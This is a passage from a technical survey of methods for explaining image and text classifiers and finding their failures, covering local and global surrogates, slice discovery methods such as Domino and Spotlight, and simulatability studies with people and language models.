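"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, almost always in the atheism class. This word has nothing to do with religion, so a reader can expect the classifier to fail on texts from other sources.

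LIME explains each class separately, so fully explaining one ImageNet prediction would take 1,000 linear models. Ribeiro and colleagues show explanations for the top three classes. If the models for two classes use the same features and the same altered versions of the input, subtracting one model from the other gives a linear estimate of the difference between the two class probabilities, which is zero where the classes tie. But LIME centres its samples on the input rather than on the boundary, so the estimate may be poor there.

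Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, fit the boundary itself, for classifiers with two classes. Their method has three steps:

1. It takes the nearest training examples that the classifier puts in the other class. On the line from the input to each of them, it finds the point where the answer changes by repeatedly halving the interval, and keeps the closest such point.
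2. It generates new inputs around this boundary point and runs the classifier on them.
3. It fits a linear model to the answers. The weights indicate the shortest way to change the class.

For images, the method works with the codes of a generative model and expresses the result in attributes the user has labelled, such as "open mouth".

They tested the new method on artificial pictures of flowers, whose classes followed a known rule about petal length, colour and other features. The surrogate agreed with the network on 97.0% of the generated inputs, which were split about evenly between the two classes. A single linear model for all the data agreed on only 73.6% of the training images. These percentages can't be compared directly because they refer to different inputs, but the distance to the boundary along the direction each model suggests can be. It was 0.6 for the new method, 1.0 for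 a version of LIME and 1.8 for the single model. On photographs of faces, the new method and LIME did about equally well. Both revealed that a network for recognising smiling women also reacted to blur, which highlighting patches of the image could not have shown.

The generative model was again a weak point. Its reconstructions of flower images changed the classifier's prediction for about 10% of test images, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested explanations only on the others.

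### Rules that keep the answer the same

A user who sees a LIME explanation can't tell which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaces LIME's feature weights with a rule that has a stated scope. An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost guarantee the classifier's answer. Among altered inputs that meet the conditions, the anchor's *precision* is the share that get the same answer as the original. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered inputs that meet the conditions.

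Their example is the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a classifier calls positive. Suppose a program makes 1,000 altered versions by replacing words at random, with these results:

| Conditions | Versions that fit | Of these, positive | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% |
| "bad" | 400 | 200 | 50% | 40% |
| "not" | 400 | 240 | 60% | 40% |
| "not" and "bad" | 200 | 194 | 97% | 20% |

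With a required precision of 95%, only the last rule is an anchor. The program starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. It keeps several promising rules as candidates and tests more altered inputs when it's still unclear which is better. If several rules are precise enough, it chooses the one with the highest coverage.

The guarantee applies only to inputs made by replacing individual words in the original. It doesn't cover "This is not a good film, and the acting is bad", which contains both words but can't be produced that way. Precision measures agreement with the classifier's own answer, not with the true label, so an anchor with 97% precision could describe a group of inputs that the classifier always gets wrong.

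Anchors are least useful near a boundary, where almost any change can alter the answer. When a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor had to include nine of the 12 facts in his record. Across three data sets and three kinds of model, the average anchor covered between 1% and 29% of test cases. When errors cluster near the boundary, as in the three-class example, they will often fall where anchors are least useful.

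### Imitating the whole classifier

A *global surrogate* imitates the classifier on all inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that imitates a neural network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions ending in a class. TREPAN can run the network on as many invented inputs as it needs, so it always has enough data to choose the questions lower in the tree. It expands the tree where this could most increase *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which tree and network agree. One question, such as "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", can replace several ordinary ones.

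Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions and warn that some networks would need very large trees for high fidelity. A simple case shows how quickly rules multiply. Suppose a classifier on the unit square answers A if x > y and B otherwise. A surrogate may use only rules such as "if x is between 0.2 and 0.4, answer A when y is below 0.3". With n such rules of equal width, it approximates the diagonal by a staircase and disagrees with the classifier on 1/(4n) of the square:

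| Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 25 | 99% |
| 250 | 99.9% |

If the boundary slants along a third feature as well, each step becomes a cell in a grid, and making the steps ten times finer takes a hundred times as many rules. More classes also require larger trees. A tree with 15 yes-or-no questions has 16 leaves, so it can predict at most 16 classes. A tree for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need at least 999 questions to include every class.

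Later researchers replaced the tree with sets of rules, and Sohns and colleagues describe work by Ming and colleagues that visualizes such rules. Ribeiro and colleagues object to global surrogates in general because users can't tell where the surrogate fails to match the model. Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off among how closely a surrogate fits, how simple it is and how many inputs it covers. In the staircase example, five rules would be simple and cover every input, but they would be wrong along the whole boundary.

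### High fidelity without any errors

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and a surrogate always gives the true class. The two agree on 950 inputs, so the surrogate has 95% fidelity, yet it reproduces none of the model's 50 errors. A second surrogate reproduces 40 of the errors, gives the true class on the other 10, and is wrong on 80 inputs that the model gets right. Its fidelity is only 91%, but a developer who checks its answers against the true classes will find 120 wrong answers, and the model is also wrong on 40 of those inputs. The model's error rate on these 120 inputs is therefore one in three, compared with one in 20 overall.

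TREPAN's results show that this is a practical problem. With two classes, whenever tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right. If a is the network's accuracy, b the tree's accuracy and F the fidelity, the share of inputs that both get wrong is therefore

$$\frac{1 + F - a - b}{2}.$$

Applied to the published figures, this formula gives the share of the network's errors that each tree reproduced:

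| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Network's errors that the tree reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Promoters, another kind of DNA sequence | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |

On both DNA tasks, a surrogate that always predicted the correct class would have had higher fidelity to the network than the tree did. The trees for heart disease and DNA coding differ by less than two points in fidelity, but one reproduced 90% of the network's errors and the other 58%.

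The flower test has the same limitation. Vlassopoulos and colleagues judged their explanations partly by how well they recovered the rule that assigned the true classes. This was a sensible standard for the network's boundary as a whole, because the network classified 98.75% of test images correctly. But even an explanation that recovered the rule perfectly would not explain the network's errors on the other 1.25%.

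To find failures, a surrogate should be fitted to the error region that Bansal and colleagues defined, so that it predicts whether the model was right or wrong on each input instead of which class the model chose. This target has two values regardless of the number of classes, so a short rule may be enough. Good measures of such a rule are the share of errors it catches and the share of the inputs it flags that are errors. Overall agreement is still the wrong measure, because a surrogate that always predicts "right" would agree with 95% of these labels.

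Unlike LIME, Anchors and TREPAN, such a surrogate can't learn from unlimited invented inputs. The classifier can label any input, but someone has to supply the true class to show whether that label is an error. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about 50 errors on 1,000 labelled inputs, or one for every 20 classes on ImageNet.

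## Finding and naming groups of inputs on which a classifier fails

*Slice discovery* is the search for groups of inputs on which a classifier does badly and that share a feature a person could name, when nobody has listed the possible features in advance. In a table of patients, a short rule about the classifier's errors can combine conditions on recorded columns, such as age and blood pressure. A photograph usually comes with only its pixels and a class label, so no column records that it is a night scene or that a person is standing in front of a bicycle.

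### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. Let X be an input, Y its true class and h the classifier, and let $S_j$ equal 1 for inputs in slice j and 0 for all others. With accuracy as the measure of performance, the classifier is weak on slice j if

$$P(h(X) = Y \mid S_j = 1) < P(h(X) = Y \mid S_j = 0) - \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the smallest gap that matters, 10 percentage points in their experiments with trained models. A slice discovery method receives the classifier and a set of labelled examples, but no information about the slices. It returns functions $\psi_v(X, Y)$, each of which marks some inputs as a group. The method succeeds if, for every true slice u, some group v satisfies

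$$P(S_u = 1 \mid \psi_v(X, Y) = 1) > \beta.$$

In words, more than a share β of the group must belong to the slice. The group can contain just a small part of the slice. If a classifier fails on all zebras, for example, a group of ten zebras is enough. The functions also use the true class, so someone who has only a new photograph cannot apply them directly. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that each slice corresponds to a concept familiar to an expert, but they do not define mathematically what makes a slice coherent.

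*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a similar definition but compares the slice with all inputs and requires it to be as coherent as possible. The paper also explains that the examples should not come from the training data, because deep networks fit that data almost perfectly and the few remaining errors reveal little about how the networks will fail on new inputs.

### Searching over labelled attributes

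The problem is much easier if someone has already labelled the attributes. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, search for slices that are conjunctions of such labels, for example "gender = female and degree = PhD". For a slice S with |S| of the n inputs, they compute

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1 - \alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar e_S$ is the average error in the slice, $\bar e$ is the average error overall, and α sets how much errors count relative to size. Only slices that score above zero qualify. With α = 0.95, a slice holding 10% of the data needs an error rate about 1.5 times the average, and one holding 1% needs about 6.2 times. At α = 0.5, no slice could qualify, even one that contained every error.

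SliceLine finds the best slices exactly, without checking every conjunction. Adding a condition can only remove inputs from a slice, so the slice's size and total error never increase. If only 20 inputs have "degree = PhD" and the minimum size is 32, SliceLine can skip every longer rule that includes this condition. It also skips rules that could not beat the best slices found so far. Auditing is hard in the worst case, but these shortcuts made an exact search practical on the real tables that Sagadeeva and Boehm tried.

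The rule that defines a slice from this search also describes it, so the slice needs no interpretation. The slice contains every input that fits the rule, including those the classifier got right. This is usually not true of slices found by methods for images.

### How Domino finds and names a slice

Suppose a network has learned to detect birds from photographs in which birds mostly appear against the sky. It now reports birds in empty skies. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, would look for this weakness in three steps:

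1. **Embed.** A separate network, CLIP, turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and it gives an image and a phrase similar embeddings if they match in meaning. Photographs of empty skies should therefore lie close together.
2. **Slice.** A *mixture model* divides the photographs into groups. It treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings with its own frequencies of true classes and predicted classes.
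3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. From a list of thousands of phrases, it then picks the one whose embedding best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best phrase might only name the class.

For the slicing step, let $z_i$ be the embedding of photograph i, $y_i$ its true class and $\hat y_i$ the predicted class. The program adjusts the groups to maximise

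$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, \big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0, the program would group photographs by their embeddings alone. A larger γ makes each group more uniform in its true and predicted classes, so that one group might consist mainly of photographs of empty sky that the network labelled "bird". The program then reports the groups where predictions and true classes differ most.

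Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weaknesses, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each weakness arose because a kind of input was rare in training, the class was correlated with an irrelevant feature, or some training labels were wrong. Domino identified 36% of the slices (the groups of inputs affected), 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first phrase describing a slice was the correct name or a synonym for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of those due to an irrelevant feature and 39% of those due to wrong labels.

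These are good results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but the first description was usually wrong or too vague to count. For photographs with an irrelevant feature, returning the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's mixture model, though with 1,000 classes this would produce a million groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues used ImageNet's tree of classes to build some of the settings, but they did not look for weaknesses in a thousand-class network.

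### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the classifier's own last hidden layer as the embedding. Their method, Spotlight, doesn't divide all the inputs into groups. It looks for one ball-shaped region where the classifier's loss is high, by choosing a centre μ and a precision τ to maximise

$$\frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau\|z_i - \mu\|^2,\, 0\big), \qquad \sum_i k_i \geq S.$$

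Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on input i, and $k_i$ is that input's weight, which falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. A larger τ makes the ball smaller. Without the minimum total weight S, the ball could shrink to the single input with the highest loss. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the data, because the images in much smaller regions had no visible theme. After finding one region, the program reduces the losses inside it and searches again.

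d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a network with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The five regions showed people at work, tools, green plants, food together with people posing, and dogs. Each region spans many classes that are hard to tell apart, much like the blocks that Alsallakh and colleagues found by reordering confusion matrices. An earlier method, GEORGE, divides each class into clusters, and it failed here because the validation set has only 50 images per class. In a collection of Amazon reviews, Spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. The images and reviews with the highest individual losses had no such theme, and many had wrong or surprising labels.

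*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which handles one class at a time. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's last hidden layer to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model to group the images. It ranks each group by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors, which favours large groups on which the classifier often fails. With both PlaneSpot and Spotlight, a person has to describe what the images in a group have in common.

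Plumb and colleagues compared the methods on networks with one to three planted weaknesses. In artificial pictures, the network had to say whether a square was present, and it had learned from wrong labels for certain combinations of shapes, colours and textures. In photographs, the weaknesses were groups such as "elephants with people". A weakness counted as found if groups that mostly belonged to it also covered most of it:

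| Method | Weaknesses found in artificial pictures | Weaknesses found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because "most" meant 80% for the artificial pictures but only 50% for the photographs. All the methods found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a network had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. A thousand-class network probably has far more than three weaknesses.

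### Coherent groups and true weaknesses

A name can fit every input in a group even if the classifier isn't weak on inputs that fit the name. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. Among 1,000 such photographs, it makes 100 errors. If a method returns only those 100, every photograph in the group fits the description "zebras with people" and the accuracy in the group is zero. A developer could then wrongly conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

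In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people draw such false conclusions. They trained a network to detect 91 kinds of object in everyday photographs, without planting any weaknesses, and chose five of those kinds: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that sampled errors at random produced four slices each, or 60 in total.

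The 15 participants were students who knew some machine learning. Each studied 12 slices and saw up to 20 photographs per slice, with the network's errors marked. For each slice, they wrote a hypothesis about where the network did badly, selected the photographs that fitted it, and rated how hard it was to write. Three people saw each slice, and together the participants wrote 180 hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find candidate photographs and picked out by hand up to 40 that fitted. They called a hypothesis correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a CLIP-selected sample of the same object in general. For 44 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 fitting photographs, so they could test only 136:

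| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the photographs.

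But how well a description fitted a slice did not predict whether the description was correct. For the two algorithms, the rank correlation between the number of fitting photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about these slices.

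Participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three descriptions matched for only 25% of the 40 slices from the algorithms, and all three differed for 30%. When descriptions of a slice conflict, at most one can be the best, so a single person's description is an unreliable summary of what the algorithm found.

The verdicts on individual hypotheses are rough. With 15 photographs and an accuracy near one half, the standard error is about 13 points, large compared with the 20-point threshold. The photographs also came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so they may have included some of the failures that participants had already seen, which would make false hypotheses look better. CLIP both selected the test photographs and provided Domino's embeddings, which may have favoured Domino. Johnson and colleagues tried two other ways of selecting or comparing photographs,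 and their main findings held, but these also relied on CLIP.

### How a method can hide the successes

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods mislead people by looking for groups with many errors. A method can easily build such a group by selecting only the failures from a larger group, even if the classifier doesn't perform poorly on the larger group.

Domino's formula shows how this can happen. In the study, γ was 10. Suppose two slices contain photographs of giraffes with similar embeddings, and the network misses the giraffe in 90% of one slice and 50% of the other. For another photograph where it misses the giraffe, the prediction term favours the weaker slice by a factor of

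$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 357.$$

For a photograph where the classifier detects the giraffe, the same term favours the other slice by a factor of $(0.5/0.1)^{10}$, or almost ten million. Two nearly identical photographs of giraffes behind a fence can therefore fall into different slices. A person who sees only the weaker slice might blame the fence, because the successes behind fences are in the other slice. Domino still produced the most correct hypotheses in the study, so this separation does not always mislead people.

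A description of a group on which a classifier fails should be treated as a guess and tested on all the inputs that fit it, including those the classifier got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a program that tries to collect every example matching a given description. It complements slice discovery, which produces the descriptions to test.

### Using human answers and medical records

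Grouping errors without guidance is difficult, so Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) add a limited number of human judgements in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. A program picks an example and asks a person whether it belongs to a given group of errors, called a slice. It learns from the answer and then picks another example, usually one it is unsure about. They tested this on online comments that a classifier would label toxic or not, using embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1 and slices that people had already labelled. For a slice called "disagree", the best program reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 answers, about 2% of the 12,504 available.

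That is a large reduction, but the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice. If 15% of comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. Some slices were also much easier to learn than others. A few hundred answers were enough for comments about women or Christians, but in tests of a simpler program, results for "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000. The experiment measures how many answers a program needs to learn a slice that people have already defined. It doesn't test whether a classifier is weak on that slice, and the method doesn't produce a description of it.

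In medicine, patient records may already contain much of the missing information. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extend Domino to chest X-rays accompanied by written reports and metadata, such as the angle of the X-ray. Their program describes a slice with words that appear more often in the records of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified patients with the same true class.

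They planted three kinds of failure and measured *Precision@10*, the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted group. Adding metadata to the images raised Precision@10 from 0.57 to 0.64 when the class was correlated with medical devices in the picture, from 0.62 to 0.76 when side views were rare in training, and from 0.67 to 0.69 when some labels were wrong. Metadata alone reached 0.91 for the rare side views, but the metadata recorded the view, so a search over labelled attributes like SliceLine's could have found this failure too.

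For wrong labels, treating all the errors as one group gave 0.67, as good as using images alone. The words were still informative about the planted weakness, which was X-rays taken from the front, because "portable" stood out in every version of the method and portable machines take X-rays from that angle. A reader needs to know some radiology to make this connection.

### Writing the description first

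A method can avoid hiding the successes by starting with a description and then measuring the errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors. A language model reads a short account of the task and proposes conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night". It proposes more after another model has described parts of the photographs. For each object and condition, a model that accepts images judges whether the condition holds. Softmax turns its logits for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1.

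GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as this score rises. It sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes it easier for a hypothesis to pass by chance, especially if some windows contain only a few objects. However, a stricter version that used a rank correlation and corrected for multiple tests worked about equally well.

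Another reason to start with sentences is that they can describe relations between objects. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a method that tags each image and searches combinations of tags. A list such as "bicycle, person, hidden" doesn't show which object is hiding the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared GH-ESD with HiBug2 on 21 weaknesses of object detectors that three experts had defined. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, and returned 102 hypotheses, compared with 3,666 tag combinations. A language model judged 74% of the hypotheses relevant to some known weakness, compared with 36% of the tag combinations.

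Hypotheses based on the task description alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, and those based on the photographs alone reached 0.21. Most of GH-ESD's success therefore came from guesses that the language model made without seeing any errors. This helps when testing the guesses, because they cannot have been fitted to the failures. It also means the method may miss weaknesses that nobody would expect.

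The test was easier than real debugging because the researchers replaced the detectors' answers with the correct ones for every object outside the known weaknesses, which removed all other errors. They also applied one description, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to different photographs. When they gave the matching images more weight in retraining, a standard measure of bicycle detection rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining.

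### Concepts inside the model

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which has no information about how the classifier reached its answer. A description can therefore fit the images but be unrelated to the cause of the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) addresses this by using *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named concepts such as "medium size" and then choose a class based only on those predictions.

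CB-SLICE begins with the inputs that such a model misclassifies. For each concept i, it computes how much the class probabilities $\hat y$ would change if the concept were definitely absent or definitely present:

$$T_i = (1 - \hat c_i)\, D\big(\hat y_{c_i = 0}, \hat y\big) + \hat c_i\, D\big(\hat y_{c_i = 1}, \hat y\big).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept, and D measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The program keeps the concepts with the largest effects and groups the errors by the predictions for these concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move inputs out of the group.

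One group consisted of land birds that the model had labelled water birds. The main concept for this group was "medium size", which the model had wrongly predicted. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so this mistake pushed the model towards the wrong class. The watery background seems a less likely cause, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In a task that involved adding two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE also found that the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2, a failure that nobody had planted.

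On four data sets with two known weaknesses each, its Precision@10 was higher than Domino's. These are the results for models that learned concepts and classes together:

| Data | Classes | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 2 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Faces | 2 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 7 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Such figures are not comparable between papers. For Domino on the bird data, Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model, whereas *GH-ESD* reports 1.00. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched validation images in which few birds had an unusual background.

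CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model and good concept labels, so developers can't apply it directly to an ordinary network. It also groups only errors, so every group has an error rate of 100%. Its concepts may explain why the model failed on those inputs, but they don't show how often it fails on other inputs with the same concepts. Liu and colleagues are considering grouping only errors in their medical method too, after a preliminary run in which this more than doubled precision for most kinds of input. Precision@10 can improve in this way even if the resulting descriptions don't predict failure any more reliably.

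### Fresh data, people and classes

None of the four newer methods has had a test like the one by Johnson and colleagues, with people who read the output and hypotheses that researchers then check:

| Method | Check of its descriptions | Tested with people who read the slices | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active slice discovery | Writes none; measures slice membership on test comments | No | 2 |
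| GH-ESD | Errors must rise with the match score on the images searched; one description also helped retraining on other images | No | Several kinds of object |
| Multimodal medical method | Compares words with images inside and outside the slice | No | 2 |
| CB-SLICE | Examples, with some counts from the data | No | 2 to 7 |

HiBug2 had a user study on a classifier of bear species, but participants only chose which of two methods they preferred. The criteria included how coherent the slices were and whether the descriptions matched the failures they expected. Given the results of Johnson and colleagues, neither coherence nor a match with expectations is good evidence that a description is true.

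Testing descriptions properly would be difficult with many classes. A description that fits a fifth of the images in one ImageNet class applies to only 10 of that class's 50 validation images, fewer than the 15 that Johnson and colleagues required. Weaknesses that span many classes, such as errors on black-and-white images of food, can be tested on more images. Of the methods compared here, only Spotlight has been used to search for them in a thousand-class network, and d'Eon and colleagues looked at the images themselves to name the groups it found.

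## Predicting single outputs and errors from explanations and confidence

A description such as "bicycle at night" covers a whole group of inputs, but someone using a classifier has to decide whether to trust each answer. Explanations of earlier answers might help them learn how the classifier behaves. The classifier's confidence might also help, because low confidence can be a sign that a particular answer is wrong, and using it doesn't require describing a group of inputs.

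### How to test whether an explanation teaches anything

*Simulatability* is how well a person or program can predict a model's output on new inputs. In a simulatability test, participants study example inputs with the model's outputs, then predict its outputs for other inputs. One group also gets an explanation with each example in the study phase. If this group predicts better than a group that studied the same examples without explanations, its participants learned something about the model from the explanations.

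Researchers have to hide the explanations of the test inputs, because an explanation can give the answer away. If a heatmap lit up the left half of a picture whenever the model answered "cat" and the right half whenever it answered "dog", participants who saw it during the test could predict every answer without understanding anything about the model. Real explanations can also give away the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which almost reveals the output.

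Scores also depend on the mix of test inputs. Like a surrogate, a participant can match most outputs of an accurate classifier just by naming the true class. Researchers therefore often choose inputs so that the classifier gets half of them wrong, which limits this strategy to 50%. With two classes, a participant who knows the true class of every input can beat 50% only by predicting which inputs the classifier gets wrong, so a balanced test also measures knowledge of the error region.

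### Heatmaps in three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such tests with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. They compared six methods for making heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then predicted the network's output for seven new ones. One group saw heatmaps computed without using the network, to control for the possibility that any heatmap would make people more attentive.

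These are the average accuracies over the three rounds, for three of the six methods:

| Shown with the images in the study phase | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

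The network that classified huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It had misclassified half of the images participants were tested on, so they had to notice the background to do well. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Occlusion helped them significantly.

In the leaves task, the network had to distinguish two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped participants. However, Colin and colleagues did not balance right and wrong predictions in this task, so participants may mainly have learned to recognise the plants. The result is therefore weak evidence that they could predict the network's errors.

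The fox images came from ImageNet. A standard network often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the test images. No heatmap method did significantly better than showing no explanation. Each group had about 30 people, who gave about 630 answers in total, so the test could have missed a benefit of around five points, but not one as large as Grad-CAM's 21 points on the huskies and wolves.

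Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed here because they show where the network's evidence is but not what it is. A heatmap can highlight a fox's ear without revealing whether the network responds to its width or its pointed tip. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that heatmaps were less useful where the regions looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the three tasks also differ in many other ways. The usual automatic measure of heatmap quality, the change in output when the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict which methods helped people.

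All three tasks had only two classes. Colin and colleagues used two classes to spare participants unnecessary mental effort, and they argue that any task with more classes can be reduced to a choice between one target class and everything else. But ImageNet would need 1,000 such tasks, and a participant who correctly predicted "not a kit fox" would still not know which of the other 999 labels the network had given. Participants also studied only 15 images, which could cover at most 1.5% of ImageNet's classes.

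### Explanations for text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two networks, again with two classes each. One network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

Everyone made a round of predictions without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In about half of the tests, participants predicted outputs for new inputs. In the others, they saw an input with its output and predicted what the network would do with an edited version. Besides LIME and Anchors, the explanations included a *prototype*, meaning the most similar known example, and a series of small edits leading across the decision boundary. Some participants saw all four kinds together.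 The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the same answers grouped first by data and then by kind of test:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits across the boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
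| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes, LIME on income records and prototypes on edited inputs, are statistically significant. Even if no explanation worked, one of the 20 would on average look significant by chance. The margins of error are also wide, between 8 and 13 points. LIME's benefit for tables is believable because a short list of weights suits a record with a few named columns, but people who saw LIME together with the other explanations gained almost nothing on the same records.

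Colin and colleagues object that participants in this design always saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. But all five groups had the same practice, and most improved little.

An accurate explanation can be useless for a new input. In one failure, the network had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited sentence began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied and participants couldn't use it to predict that the output would change to negative.

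Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted outputs better after seeing explanations they rated highly. The combined explanations were among the best rated in both tasks but did not clearly improve predictions in either. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what users can predict.

### Language models in place of participants

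Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as the participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 texts with a classifier's outputs and asked it to predict the outputs for 20 others. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40 texts. The explanations were *concepts*, patterns in the classifier's internal features that a program finds and describes with typical words. Running 24,560 variants of the test cost about $7.

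When the prompt contained the real class names, the explanations made no clear difference, since GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts without them and apparently did. The explanations clearly helped once labels such as "Class_0" replaced names such as "surgeon". Two Gemini models ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order as GPT-4o-mini. But agreement among language models does not show that people would rank the methods the same way, and *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof they would.

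Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found problems with both versions of the test. With real class names, language models scored above 70% on several data sets after reading only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Half of the test inputs were errors, so a perfect classifier would have scored 50%. If a is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the language model matched, and b the share of its errors, the score is

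$$\frac{a + b}{2}.$$

Since a cannot exceed 1, a score of 70% requires b to be at least 0.4. The language models therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. The same texts may have been hard for both to classify, or some of the official labels may have been wrong.

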